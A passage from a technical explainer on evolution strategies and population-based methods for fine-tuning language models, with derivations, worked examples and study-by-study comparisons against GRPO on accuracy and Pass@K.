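GENOME keeps a population of language models and changes their weights directly. Zhang, Ye and colleagues presented it at the ACL conference in July 2026, in *Nature-Inspired Population-Based Evolution of Large Language Models*, and their March 2025 preprint describes the experiments in detail. They trained ten adapters for a two-billion-weight Gemma model, each on a different kind of data. Every member of the initial population was a random mixture of two of these adapters.

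The standard run had a population of ten and lasted ten generations. Fitness was the score on 200 examples of the new task. Fitter models were more likely to reproduce, and each child was an average of two parents, weighted by fitness. If the parents scored 60 and 40, each of the child's weights was 60% of the first parent's value plus 40% of the second's. Each model had a 30% chance of mutating, which added noise with σ = 0.001 to about a fifth of its adapter weights. Selection kept the best few models and filled the remaining places at random, with fitter models more likely to be chosen.

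An extended version, GENOME+, also moves each model towards the best ones and away from the worst. At the end it combines the answers of the three models that scored highest on the 200 examples. Zhang and colleagues averaged the test results over five runs:

| Test | Best initial expert | GENOME | GENOME+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, general knowledge | 52.9% | 56.7% | 56.4% |
| GSM8K, grade-school maths | 40.8% | 49.3% | 51.2% |
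| DROP, reasoning about a text | 30.4% | 35.3% | 47.1% |

The paper's largest reported gain, 54.8%, is the relative improvement on DROP from 30.4 for a single expert to 47.1 for three models answering together. Without the combined answers, GENOME+ scored 37.0, so most of that gain came from using several models at once, which also requires more computation for every answer. GENOME's single model improved on the best expert by 16%.

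Across three tests, replacing selection with a random choice lowered GENOME+'s scores by an average of 14.7%, and removing mutation lowered them by 4.7%. Removing crossover lowered them by 3.7%, so averaging these adapters did not cause the collapse that Uriot and Izzo saw in networks trained separately from scratch. Results improved as the population grew from 10 to 40 models, but each added model also has to be scored. On one consumer graphics card, a GENOME+ run with ten models took about 33 to 100 minutes, depending on the task.

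Population-based training, introduced by Max Jaderberg and colleagues at DeepMind in 2017, combines evolution with gradient training. Every network's weights are trained by gradients, while evolution adjusts training settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each gradient step. From time to time, the program replaces the weights and settings of the worst networks with copies from better ones, changes the copied settings slightly, and continues training.

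This can find a schedule of settings that change during training, whereas an ordinary search usually compares settings that stay fixed for a whole run. However, it needs gradients and enough hardware to train many networks at once. Because selection happens before training ends, it can also favour settings that help immediately but lead to a worse final network.

### Matching the method to the task

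The sizes below come from the experiments described above and are not fixed limits. The last column shows how much each method depends on differences between candidates.

| Method | Number of weights | Cost of scoring | Need for diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm with mutation only | Up to about four million | Must be low, with 1,000 or more candidates per generation | Moderate; several parents keep different solutions alive |
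| NEAT | Small networks whose best structure is unknown | Must be low, with thousands of evaluations | High; species protect new structures |
| CMA-ES | A few thousand at most, including adapter values in a large model | Can be moderate, with about 2,000 evaluations in ESSA | Low; one cloud of candidates around one centre |
| Evolutionary merging | Six mixing numbers for models with seven billion weights | High, with 1,000 merged models tested on 1,069 problems each | High among the source models, which must have different skills but share a base |
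| GENOME | Adapters for a two-billion-weight model | Moderate, with 200 examples per candidate | High; 10 to 40 models, made from different experts |
| Population-based training | Any network that gradients can train, but only a few evolved settings | Very high, because every candidate is a training run | Moderate; the settings must differ enough to compare |

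## Computing the weight update in an evolution strategy

A plain evolution strategy needs only one formula to turn the scores of N candidates into a change to every weight of the central network. The formula is derived from how the candidates' average score would change if the central network's weights changed.

### The smoothed objective

Let f(W) be the fitness of a network with weights W, and let d be the number of weights. An evolution strategy climbs a smoothed version of f, the average fitness of the networks scattered around W:

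J(W) = E[f(W + σε)]

Here ε is a list of d random numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and E stands for the average over all such lists.

To find the slope of J, write x = W + σε for a candidate's weights and p(x) for the probability density of drawing them. J(W) is then the integral of f(x)p(x) over all x. If W moves slightly, the fitness at each point x stays the same and only the density changes. The density is proportional to exp(−|x − W|²/2σ²), so its derivative with respect to W is p(x)(x − W)/σ². Because x − W = σε, the slope is:

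∇J(W) = (1/σ) E[f(W + σε) ε]

The formula contains no derivative of f, so f can have jumps, as a count of correct answers does. A program cannot average over every possible random change, so it draws N of them and uses the estimate:

g = (1/(Nσ)) Σ f(W + σεᵢ) εᵢ

Smoothing also affects which networks the search favors. Suppose the fitness of a single weight w is 10 within 0.1 of w = 0, 6 within 2 of w = 10, and zero everywhere else. With σ = 1, only 8% of the candidates sampled around w = 0 land on the narrow peak, so J is about 0.8 there. Around w = 10, 95% land on the broad peak, and J is about 5.7. With σ = 0.02, nearly all candidates sampled around either point land on its peak, so J is about 10 at w = 0 and 6 at w = 10.

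This probably explains why the walking networks that Lehman, Chen and colleagues trained with an evolution strategy tolerated random weight changes so well. The tolerance applies to changes of roughly the size of σ, and does not imply that the networks also cope better with unfamiliar inputs.

### The algorithm for language models

Qiu and colleagues simplified the estimate. One generation of their algorithm runs as follows:

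1. The program draws a random seed for each of the N candidates.
2. For the first candidate, it generates ε from the seed and adds σε to the weights in place, layer by layer.
3. The changed model answers a batch of questions by greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. Two candidates can therefore differ in score only because their weights differ, and not because one was lucky in sampling its answers.
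4. The program regenerates and subtracts the same numbers, then moves on to the next candidate.
5. Once it has all N scores, it subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. The results are called z-scores.
6. It regenerates each candidate's random changes from the seed, multiplies them by α/N and by the candidate's z-score, and adds them to the weights, again layer by layer.

The update is therefore:

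W ← W + (α/N) Σ zᵢεᵢ

The factor 1/σ has disappeared into α. Different machines can test different candidates, and they only need to exchange seeds and scores.

Generating answers takes the most compute. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) ran this algorithm on a seven-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model with 30 candidates, 800 puzzles per batch and 500 generations. Each run therefore needed 12 million answers.

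### One step with two weights

Suppose a network has two weights and only the first affects its fitness, which is −(w₁ − 3)². The central network starts at (0, 0), with a fitness of −9. Let σ be 1 and α be 0.5, and suppose the two random changes are (1, 1) and (−1, −1).

| Random change | Candidate's weights | Fitness | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | −4 | +1 |
| (−1, −1) | (−1, −1) | −16 | −1 |

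The mean fitness is −10 and the standard deviation is 6, which gives the z-scores in the last column. The update is 0.5 × ½ × [(+1)(1, 1) + (−1)(−1, −1)] = (0.5, 0.5). The centre moves to (0.5, 0.5), where its fitness is −6.25.

The second weight moved as far as the first, although it has no effect on fitness. Each score measures a whole candidate, so the scores don't show which weight caused the difference. The original estimate g has the same problem, giving (6, 6) when the true slope is (6, 0). With the random changes (1, −1) and (−1, 1), the scores would have been the same as before, and the centre would have moved to (0.5, −0.5). The idle weight's moves average out to zero over many draws, but it still moves in each generation, and over a long run these moves can carry it far from where it started.

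The example also shows that z-scores can prevent the steps from shrinking near the peak. Suppose w₁ has reached 2.9. With the original random changes, the candidates score −0.81 and −1.21, which again become +1 and −1. The centre jumps to 3.4, where its fitness is lower, and in the next generation it jumps back to 2.9. Without normalisation, the estimated slope for w₁ would have fallen from 6 to 0.2, and the steps would have shrunk with it.

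Cho and Han prove that normalising two unequal values erases the size of the gap between them. This can be very damaging with two pairs of candidates. If one pair differs by one question out of 16 and the other pair ties, their advantages are 1/16 and 0, which normalisation turns into +1 and −1. The tied pair contained no information, but the update subtracts its random change at full strength. This is probably why Cho and Han's runs with two pairs collapsed until they switched normalisation off. The same happened with three sizes of Qwen2.5, on both maths and question classification, although the smallest model did not improve on maths even without normalisation.

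Normalisation seems to help with larger populations. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared training with and without z-scores and got higher rewards with them almost from the start. The two results are compatible, because dozens of scores give a much steadier standard deviation than two, and a single uninformative candidate has little influence in a larger population. Z-scores also make α independent of the score's units, so the same value can work for a reward between 0 and 1 and for one measured in characters.

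### EGGROLL and very large populations

A graphics processor works fastest when it loads a weight once and applies it to many inputs. In a plain evolution strategy, every candidate has different weights, so testing thousands of candidates requires producing and loading a full set for each. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) presents EGGROLL, a method that avoids most of this work.

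Take one layer's grid of weights M, with m rows and n columns. A plain evolution strategy adds a grid E of mn independent random numbers. EGGROLL draws two thin grids instead, A with m rows and r columns and B with n rows and r columns, and multiplies them:

E = ABᵀ/√r

The number r is the rank of E and can be as small as 1. For a 4,096 × 4,096 layer, a rank-1 change needs 8,192 random numbers instead of 16.8 million.

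The program never has to build E when it tests a candidate. For an input u, the layer's output is:

u(M + σE)ᵀ = uMᵀ + (σ/√r)(uB)Aᵀ

The large product uMᵀ uses the same M for every candidate, so the processor can compute it for all of them in a single operation. The correction takes little computation. At rank 1, uB is a single number, which the program multiplies by the list A.

Sarkar and colleagues report that their method trains billion-weight models about a hundred times faster than a plain evolution strategy when the population is large. Their program reached up to 91% of the speed of running the unchanged model on the same processor. The largest population they tested had 1,048,576 candidates. The speedup should be smaller for a run like Qiu and colleagues', in which each of 30 candidates answers a large batch of questions, because the time spent loading a candidate's weights is spread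 over the whole batch.

Although each random change has low rank, their weighted sum usually does not. For example, suppose one rank-1 grid has a 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere, and another has a 1 in the bottom right corner and zeros elsewhere. If their z-scores are a and b, the weighted sum has a and b on its diagonal and has rank 2. In general, the rank of the update is the smallest of Nr, m and n. In all of Sarkar and colleagues' experiments, Nr was larger than the layer's smaller dimension, so the update could have full rank. But with 30 rank-1 candidates, the update to a 4,096-by-4,096 layer would have a rank of only 30 in each generation. LoRA adapters are more restrictive, since the total change they make to a layer keeps the same low rank throughout training.

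The entries of ABᵀ do not follow a normal distribution. At rank 1, each entry is the product of two random numbers, so very small and very large values are more common than in a normal distribution. EGGROLL still uses the update formula for normally distributed changes. Sarkar and colleagues prove that the resulting error shrinks as 1/r, faster than the usual 1/√r, because the random numbers are symmetric around zero. They also prove that even at rank 1 the error goes to zero as the number of weights grows, if σ is small enough and the fitness is smooth near the centre.

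A random change σε has a length of about σ√d, so with a fixed σ, candidates in larger networks lie further from the centre. In the same work, Sarkar and colleagues prove that the expected update approaches the gradient of f itself, not only that of the smoothed J, if σ shrinks faster than 1/√d as networks grow. If σ shrinks exactly at that rate, some effects of the landscape's higher-order shape remain. If it shrinks more slowly, the expected update can grow without limit, even on some smooth landscapes.

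For seven billion weights, 1/√d is about 0.000012, while Qiu and colleagues used a σ of 0.001, roughly 84 times as large. The theorem describes what happens as networks grow and gives no cutoff for a particular network, so the larger σ does not show that their runs were unstable. But with σ this far above 1/√d, we can't assume that a run simply approximates gradient training.

### Why 30 candidates can be enough

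Thirty random directions in a space of seven billion dimensions are almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to the gradient. Most researchers therefore expected an evolution strategy to need a population that grew with the number of weights.

Dailey and colleagues split the update into a part along the gradient and a part perpendicular to it. If fitness is locally linear, a candidate's z-score equals u, the component of its random change along the gradient. The update multiplies each random change by its z-score, so its expected length along the gradient is α times the average of u². That average is 1, so the expected length is α regardless of the number of candidates, N. The perpendicular part has a typical length of α√((d − 1)/N), where d is the number of weights. With 30 candidates, seven billion weights and α = 0.0005, the network moves 0.0005 along the gradient and about 7.6 perpendicular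 to it, some 15,000 times as far. Using 3,000 candidates would reduce the perpendicular movement to 0.76 without increasing the movement along the gradient.

A small population is therefore sufficient if the sideways movement does little harm. Dailey and colleagues approximate the expected gain in one generation by:

α|g|² / √(|g|² + (σ²/2)tr(Q²) + s²/σ²) − (α²/2N)tr(Q)

In this formula, g is the true gradient, and Q describes how sharply fitness curves downwards in each direction. tr(Q) is the sum of these curvatures, and tr(Q²) is the sum of their squares. The jitter s measures how much scores jump when tiny changes to the weights flip individual answers. The number of candidates, N, appears only in the last term, the damage from sideways movement, so adding candidates gains almost nothing once that term is small.

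To test this, the team took networks saved during training on small Sudoku puzzles and computed 30 separate updates for each of several population sizes (N). The average gain rose with N and levelled off at about 30, while the length of the update kept falling.

They also found that the search can progress even when every candidate is worse than the central network. Early in training, many candidates scored higher than the centre. Later almost none did, yet the centre kept improving. In such a high-dimensional space, all random changes have almost exactly the same length, so curvature lowers all the candidates' scores by a similar amount. Subtracting the mean score removes this shared drop, and the remaining differences still indicate which directions are better. The centre then moves only about an eleventh of the candidates' distance from it, which is short enough to avoid most of the drop.

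Two checks support this account. Dailey and colleagues tested 300 random directions at several distances and found that those that scored relatively well at a large distance also tended to do so at a small one. They then replaced the weighted average with the direction of the single best candidate, scaled down to the length of a normal update. Training still worked but made less progress, so averaging has a benefit beyond finding one good direction.

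The formula is consistent with Salimans and colleagues' argument that extra weights need not make a search harder, because a weight that has no effect on fitness adds nothing to tr(Q). Liang, Song and colleagues (2026) propose in *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning* that language models have few strongly curved directions, and that the number of these directions does not grow in proportion to model size.

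Liang and colleagues tested whether improvements become harder to find in larger models. For Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, they scored 240 random changes on each of three tasks and calculated the expected gain from the best of N. The gain levelled off at about 30 to 40 candidates, with no consistent shift as the models grew. The levelling off alone is weak evidence about the landscape, because the expected maximum of almost any set of random scores rises more slowly as N increases. The lack of a consistent shift across a 14-fold range of model sizes is more informative. But the experiment measured the gain from the best candidate, not from the weighted average that an evolution strategy uses, and it did not measure the curvatures directly.

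Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, offer a different explanation, that pretrained networks are surrounded by better ones. They define solution density as the probability that a random weight change with a given σ raises a model's score by at least some margin. With σ = 0.001, this density rose steadily with model size across the Qwen2.5 family. Most of the successful changes improved one task but made others worse. Pretraining also mattered. They found useful variants near a small network trained to continue several kinds of curves, such as straight lines and sine waves, but none near an untrained network.

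Gan and Isola also built a method that tries up to 5,000 random changes, keeps the best 50 models and combines their answers by vote. Its success is weaker evidence for their explanation than it seems, because some of the gain came from fixing the format of answers that were already correct. On grade-school maths with a three-billion-weight model, these fixes added 19.0 points of accuracy, while solving problems the original model had got wrong added 12.3.

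In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) then matched most of the gains without changing any weights. They gave each copy of the model a fixed set of random preferences for certain tokens, selected the best copies and combined their answers by vote. On a set of 500 competition problems, this raised a seven-billion-weight model's score from 63.3% to 81.3%, while random changes to all the weights reached 74.7%. Varied answers, selection and voting can therefore account for these gains. Dufour and colleagues do not rule out that good networks lie densely around the pretrained one, but this is no longer needed to explain the voting results.

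Density can explain at most the early part of a run, because in Dailey and colleagues' experiments the search kept improving after better candidates had almost vanished from the population. Low total curvature explains both stages, so it is currently the stronger explanation.

If larger models really have more good solutions nearby, they might need fewer candidates. Ba and colleagues trained three Qwen2.5 models on the same maths problems with different population sizes. After 300 updates, the smoothed training rewards were:

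| Model | N = 8 | N = 16 | N = 32 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion weights | 0.442 | 0.494 | 0.525 | 0.529 |
| 1.5 billion weights | 0.828 | 0.839 | 0.845 | 0.844 |
| 3 billion weights | 0.890 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.903 |

Ba and colleagues conclude that the required population shrinks as models grow, because 16 candidates came within 0.01 of the result for 64 in the two larger models but not in the smallest. However, the larger models had less room to improve. The shortfall from using 16 candidates instead of 64 was 7.5% of the reward still missing at N = 64 for the smallest model, 3.3% for the middle one and 3.1% for the largest, so most of the difference is between the smallest model and the other two. Together with Liang and colleagues' results, this is good evidence that larger models do not need larger populations, at least up to seven billion weights, but much weaker evidence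 that they need smaller ones.

Dailey and colleagues' formula could predict a suitable population size in advance if researchers could measure the curvature and jitter of a real language model, but the team leaves open whether such measurement is practical during a run. It is also unclear why pretraining leaves a model so tolerant of sideways movement. Pretraining is not always necessary, since Dailey and colleagues trained an image classifier with 60,000 weights from a random start using only 16 candidates. Sarkar and colleagues needed large populations to train a language model from scratch, and no one has yet shown which property of the task or the network explains the difference.

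### Setting N, σ and α

Qiu and colleagues' settings of N = 30, σ = 0.001 and α = 0.0005 are a reasonable start for fine-tuning a language model of up to about eight billion weights. The small image classifier needed much larger values, σ = 0.04 and α = 0.02. In both cases α is half of σ, which is a convenient first guess for other networks when the scores are z-scores. Published values are not always directly comparable, because an α meant for unnormalised scores may not include the factor 1/σ, which is 1,000 when σ is 0.001, and some papers count N in pairs.

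N can be tested directly by taking one saved network, computing several independent updates with each of 15, 30 and 60 candidates, and comparing the average gain on a large batch. If updates with 60 candidates gain no more than those with 30, the extra computation is better used for more generations. Testing candidates in mirrored pairs, as Cho and Han do, cancels noise when both copies process the same fixed text, but Ba and colleagues found no benefit on maths problems. They attribute this to the two copies' answers diverging after a few tokens, so that the errors in their scores no longer cancel.

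The choice of σ is a compromise. If it is too small, jitter hides the differences between candidates. If it is too large, a candidate's score no longer indicates whether a short step in the same direction would help. According to Dailey and colleagues, the best value is:

σ* = (2s²/tr(Q²))^(1/4)

Because of the fourth root, the best σ is fairly insensitive to s and Q. If the jitter averages out over questions, quadrupling the batch halves s and lowers the best σ by only about 30%. Without estimates of s and Q, the practical way to choose σ is to run a few short trials with values such as 0.0003, 0.001 and 0.003, and compare the central networks.

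Counting the candidates that beat the centre is a poor way to choose σ. On the Sudoku task, a σ of 0.0001 or 0.00025 produced more such candidates than 0.001 did, but progress was much slower. Every candidate scoring below the centre is therefore not a reason to reduce σ. A better warning sign is that random changes rank differently when the program scores them again at half the distance, because the scores then contain little information about direction.

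With z-scores, each step has a length of about α√(d/N) whatever the scores are, so a search near a peak keeps moving as far as it did at the start, like the two-weight network jumping between 2.9 and 3.4. In Dailey and colleagues' formula, the gain is proportional to α and the damage to α², so too large an α can make the network worse. The formula's best α is proportional to N. Cho and Han derive a similar rule for continuous, unnormalised scores. Under their rule, 10 candidate pairs for 300 generations, with a third of the update scale, should move the network about as far and as reliably as 30 pairs for 100 generations. The choice then depends mainly on how many candidates the hardware can test at once.

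Constant settings may also stop working during a run. When Liang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-weight model on 100 maths problems, its training reward rose, peaked and then fell. They explain this with a simplified landscape that has a few strongly curved directions and many weakly curved ones. The search quickly gains what it can from the strongly curved directions, while random movement along the weakly curved ones slowly builds up and begins to lower fitness. They suggest increasing N, reducing σ or reducing α as training continues, or stopping near the peak. Detecting the peak requires scoring the central network as well as the candidates, which adds about 3% to the computation per generation with a population of 30. Saving the best central network found so far protects against a later decline.

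## Deciding between evolution and gradient training

Evolution strategies and GRPO now reach similar accuracy when fine-tuning language models on problems with checkable answers. GRPO usually does better when only the first answer counts, and evolution does better when a user can draw many answers and check them. No other method yet rivals gradient-based training for building a large language model from scratch.

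The first large comparisons, in 2017, were also mixed. On 51 Atari games, Salimans and colleagues' evolution strategy beat A3C, a gradient-based reinforcement learning method, on 23 and lost on 28, using about the same amount of computation. On simulated robots, it matched another gradient method's final scores but needed up to ten times as many simulated steps on the harder tasks. Evolution was much less efficient at image classification, where the correct answers are known. Xingwen Zhang, Jeff Clune and Kenneth Stanley used it to train a network of about three million weights to recognise handwritten digits, and reached 99% accuracy. But according to Dailey and colleagues, matching backpropagation's progress per update took populations of thousands to hundreds of thousands.

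### Accuracy on a single answer

Much of the recent evidence comes from Countdown, a puzzle in which a model has to combine a few given numbers into a target. From 49, 41 and 73, for example, it can make 17 by writing 49 − (73 − 41). Qiu and colleagues trained seven models on 200 of these puzzles and tested them on 2,000 others. Their evolution strategy used the same settings for every model, with 30 candidates and 500 generations, which comes to three million scored answers. The gradient methods stopped after the same number. They were GRPO, a variant called Dr. GRPO, and PPO (proximal policy optimization), an older method that trains a second network to predict rewards. The revised version of February 2026 gives these accuracies:

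| Model | Before training | Best gradient method | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1% | 13.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.7% | 31.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 10.0% | 43.8% | 60.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 31.2% | 57.5% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4% | 14.9% | 16.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 3.2% | 47.8% | 51.6% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

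Evolution led on all seven models, but the size of its lead depends on which GRPO program it is compared with. On the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model, one GRPO program reached 13.9% and another 27.8%. That 14-point difference is more than twice evolution's lead over the best gradient method. Qiu and colleagues tuned the weaker program's settings but ran the stronger one with its standard settings for maths.

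Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, repeated the comparison with the same evolution code and the same software library as the stronger GRPO program. They trained two models on 200 examples from each of four tasks:

| Task | Qwen2.5-1.5B, ES | Qwen2.5-1.5B, GRPO | Llama-3.2-1B, ES | Llama-3.2-1B, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 53.0% | 56.4% | 15.2% | 37.6% |
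| GSM8K | 77.4% | 80.4% | 55.2% | 53.8% |
| MATH, competition maths | 59.1% | 63.2% | 32.2% | 35.6% |
| OlympiadBench, olympiad problems | 15.2% | 18.2% | 5.6% | 5.9% |

GRPO scored higher than evolution in seven of the eight comparisons. Abdi and colleagues write that evolution came within three to four points of GRPO for both models, but on Countdown with Llama it was 22.4 points behind. Their evolution result for that model is close to Qiu and colleagues' 16.8%. Their GRPO result is more than twice the 14.9% that Qiu and colleagues got from the same library, so the two papers differ on this model almost entirely in their GRPO results.

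With the Qwen model, both methods did far better at Countdown in Abdi and colleagues' experiment than in Qiu and colleagues'. Scoring may explain part of the difference, because Abdi and colleagues report each run's highest validation accuracy, while Qiu and colleagues tested their evolved models after a fixed 500 generations.

Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, tried a range of settings for both methods before comparing them. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 200 examples per task and tested it on 2,000, or 500 for maths:

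| Task | Before training | GRPO | ES, 100 generations | ES, 300 generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 20.5% | 74.5% | 75.1% | 78.6% |
| Maths | 61.8% | 68.8% | 72.4% | 74.0% |
| Chemistry | 63.4% | 74.9% | 68.1% | 76.5% |
| BoolQ, yes-or-no questions about a text | 83.7% | 86.6% | 87.2% | 88.1% |

Evolution beat GRPO on all four tasks, by 1.5 to 5.2 points, when it ran for 300 generations, but it was almost seven points behind on chemistry with 100. The table includes only one length of GRPO run, so it is unclear whether GRPO would also have improved with more training. The longer evolution runs also damaged earlier skills when the team trained one model on the four tasks in turn.

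For harder maths, Qiu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with evolution and compared it with three published models that other teams had trained with reinforcement learning. Averaged over five tests, their best saved network scored 48.3%, up from 26.5% before training. The published models scored 49.6%, 45.1% and 40.8%, so evolution was competitive with heavily tuned gradient training. The comparison slightly favours evolution, because the team had no separate validation set and chose which saved networks to report by their test scores. They describe this as standard practice in the field.

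Qiu and colleagues did no gradient runs for their two other tests. On ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles about patterns in coloured grids, a 14-billion-weight Qwen model went from 0.2% to 29.5%. They cite an earlier report in which GRPO gained very little on these puzzles. On four-by-four Sudoku, a three-billion-weight model went from 2.5% to 69.5% in the main results, or from 2% to 66.5% in the appendix. The Sudoku run used 32 candidates, 800 puzzles per batch and 2,500 generations, for a total of 64 million answers. Both results show that evolution can teach a model tasks it almost always failed, but not that it does so better or with less compute than GRPO.

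### Why the studies disagree

Qiu and colleagues, Abdi and colleagues, and Hoy and colleagues all trained on 200 Countdown examples, so training set size can't explain why their rankings differ. But such a small set makes each ranking less certain, because a different 200 examples could reverse a three-point gap and a model can memorise the set during a long run.

Tuning is a more likely cause. Hoy and colleagues settled on a GRPO learning rate of 0.00001 after trying several settings. Qiu and colleagues ran their stronger GRPO program at a tenth of that rate, so the model may still have been learning when the run reached the limit of three million answers. This is only a plausible explanation, because the two teams used different models and the best rate can vary between models.

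"The same budget" can also mean either the same number of answers or the same amount of computation. Qiu and colleagues allowed both methods the same number of answers, which gives GRPO more computation because it also backpropagates through the answers it samples. Ba and colleagues matched computation instead, and paired 32 evolution candidates with eight GRPO answers per question. Matching the number of answers favours the method that learns more from each one, while matching computation favours the method that uses less computation per answer.

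Sarkar and colleagues compared EGGROLL, their evolution strategy that makes low-rank random changes to the weights, with the gradient method GRPO, giving both the same hardware and time. When they trained a 1.5-billion-weight RWKV-7 model on Countdown with one GPU, EGGROLL reached 35% validation accuracy and GRPO reached 23%. EGGROLL could produce 1,024 answers at once, compared with 64 for GRPO. EGGROLL also scored higher on GSM8K with a seven-billion-weight model and eight GPUs.

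RWKV models are unusually well suited to evolutionary search because they are recurrent networks, which read text step by step and carry forward a memory of fixed size. A transformer's memory grows with the length of the text, leaving less room for candidates. When Sarkar and colleagues trained Qwen transformers, EGGROLL and GRPO performed about equally well.

Qiu and colleagues' wide margins on Countdown are therefore probably due more to weak GRPO runs than to a special strength of evolution. Hoy and colleagues provide the best evidence that evolution can match a tuned GRPO, but evolution's advantage in their results depends on the number of generations. A gap of a few points in either direction is a poor reason to choose one method over the other.

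### One answer or many

The methods differ more consistently when a model can answer the same question several times. Pass@K is the share of problems for which at least one of K sampled answers is correct, so Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. To estimate it for one problem, a program samples n answers, counts the c correct ones, and calculates:

Pass@K = 1 − C(n − c, K) / C(n, K)

C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K answers from n, so the fraction is the chance that all K are wrong. If one of four answers is correct and K is 2, three of the six possible pairs contain only wrong answers, so Pass@2 is 0.5.

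Training can raise Pass@1 while lowering Pass@K. Suppose a model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. Its Pass@1 is 50%, and its Pass@32 is about 98%, because 32 attempts are usually enough to solve the second problem once. If training raises the first rate to 100% and lowers the second to 2%, Pass@1 rises to 51% but Pass@32 falls to about 74%.

GRPO can push a model in this direction because it reinforces only the successful answers it samples. If a correct line of reasoning has a 1% chance of appearing, a group of eight answers contains it less than 8% of the time. A common correct answer appears in almost every group, and each time GRPO makes it more likely, other answers become less likely. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability across possible answers. It is zero when the model always gives the same answer and highest when all answers are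 equally likely. Researchers call a large drop in entropy during training "entropy collapse".

In August 2026, Ba and colleagues tested whether evolution has the same effect. They trained three models on GSM8K and tested them on six tasks, and trained a fourth, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on harder problems and tested it on four sets of competition maths. These are the averages:

| Model | Pass@1: base | GRPO | ES | Pass@32: base | GRPO | ES |
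|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.0 | 42.9 | 41.5 | 80.2 | 79.9 | 80.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.1 | 47.1 | 45.9 | 78.6 | 77.0 | 80.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.1 | 61.0 | 59.6 | 83.0 | 81.5 | 83.1 |
| DeepSeek distilled, 1.5B | 47.7 | 52.9 | 49.9 | 77.4 | 78.0 | 78.9 |

GRPO had the highest Pass@1 for every model, and evolution had the highest Pass@32. In 15 of the 18 combinations of model and task in the GSM8K experiment, GRPO scored below the untrained model on both Pass@16 and Pass@32. During training, the smallest Qwen model's entropy on a set of science questions dropped substantially under GRPO but stayed nearly constant under evolution.

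However, evolution raised Pass@32 by only 0.1 to 1.8 points over the base models, and on the seven-billion-weight model Pass@1 fell. Evolution largely kept the range of correct answers that the models already had and widened it only slightly. On the harder maths problems, GRPO also finished slightly above the base model at Pass@32, so it does not always narrow a model's range.

Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Best Guess*, found the same pattern in models with up to 32 billion weights. They share a laboratory with Qiu and colleagues, but the agreement is more convincing because Ba and colleagues work elsewhere. Hayes and colleagues trained six Qwen models on GSM8K with evolution and with reinforcement learning, using equal computation. Evolution usually caught up with reinforcement learning when the models were allowed two answers per question, and led when they were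 allowed more. For the larger models, they compared their evolved networks with other teams' published networks trained by reinforcement learning.

An obvious objection is that evolution may keep more answers simply because it learns less. To test this, Hayes and colleagues counted the problems that a seven-billion-weight maths model gained and lost through training:

| Test | Gained, ES | Gained, RL | Lost, ES | Lost, RL |
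|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 17 |
| OlympiadBench | 56 | 33 | 15 | 49 |
| Minerva | 22 | 16 | 6 | 40 |

A problem counts as gained if the base model failed it and the trained model solved it, and as lost if the reverse happened. Some of these changes will be luck, because a model that rarely solves a problem may succeed in one set of samples and fail in the next. But luck affects both methods, and evolution gained 84 problems and lost 24, while gradient training gained 52 and lost 106. These results are hard to explain if evolution simply left the model unchanged.

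It is less clear why evolution preserves more answers. Ba and colleagues point to the variety of its candidates. If one network solves a problem 90% of the time and another solves it 10% of the time, sampling one answer from each gives at least one correct answer 91% of the time. Sampling two answers from a single network with a 50% success rate does so only 75% of the time. But an evolution strategy discards its candidates and keeps the central network. Ba and colleagues prove that this network can inherit the advantage if its success rates stay close enough to those of a reward-weighted mixture of the candidates. Their accuracy results are consistent with this account but do not show that real runs meet the condition.

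A high Pass@K is useful only if something can pick out the correct answer, such as a test suite for code or a proof checker. Without one, a program can take the most common of K answers. Hayes and colleagues tried this on three maths tests, and evolution again overtook reinforcement learning as K grew. On two of the tests, the reinforcement-learning model's most common answers were less accurate than the base model's. More than a quarter of the problems it had lost had an answer entropy near zero. On these, it gave the same wrong answer almost every time, so sampling more answers could not help.

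Ba and colleagues combined the two methods, using evolution for the first half of training and GRPO for the second. With the DeepSeek model, this gave a Pass@1 of 52.3, almost as high as GRPO's, and the highest Pass@32 of all, 79.2. With Llama, the same sequence scored below GRPO alone on both measures. The combination is worth trying when both Pass@1 and Pass@32 matter, but it is not a reliable improvement.

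Developers can also make gradient training preserve more variety. Hayes and colleagues list several methods, including penalties for moving away from the original model and rewards for sets of different answers, but these add settings that are hard to tune. Sarkar and colleagues demonstrated that an evolution strategy can use Pass@K itself as the fitness function.

### Long tasks with one reward at the end

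Evolution should have a larger advantage when a model takes many actions before it receives a reward, because the variance of a simple policy-gradient estimate grows with the number of actions. *Agentic ESOpt* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a Sudoku task in which a four-billion-weight Qwen3.5 model fills in at most one cell per turn and receives a reward only if it completes the puzzle. The puzzles had 5, 10 or 15 numbers removed, so completing them took at least that many turns.

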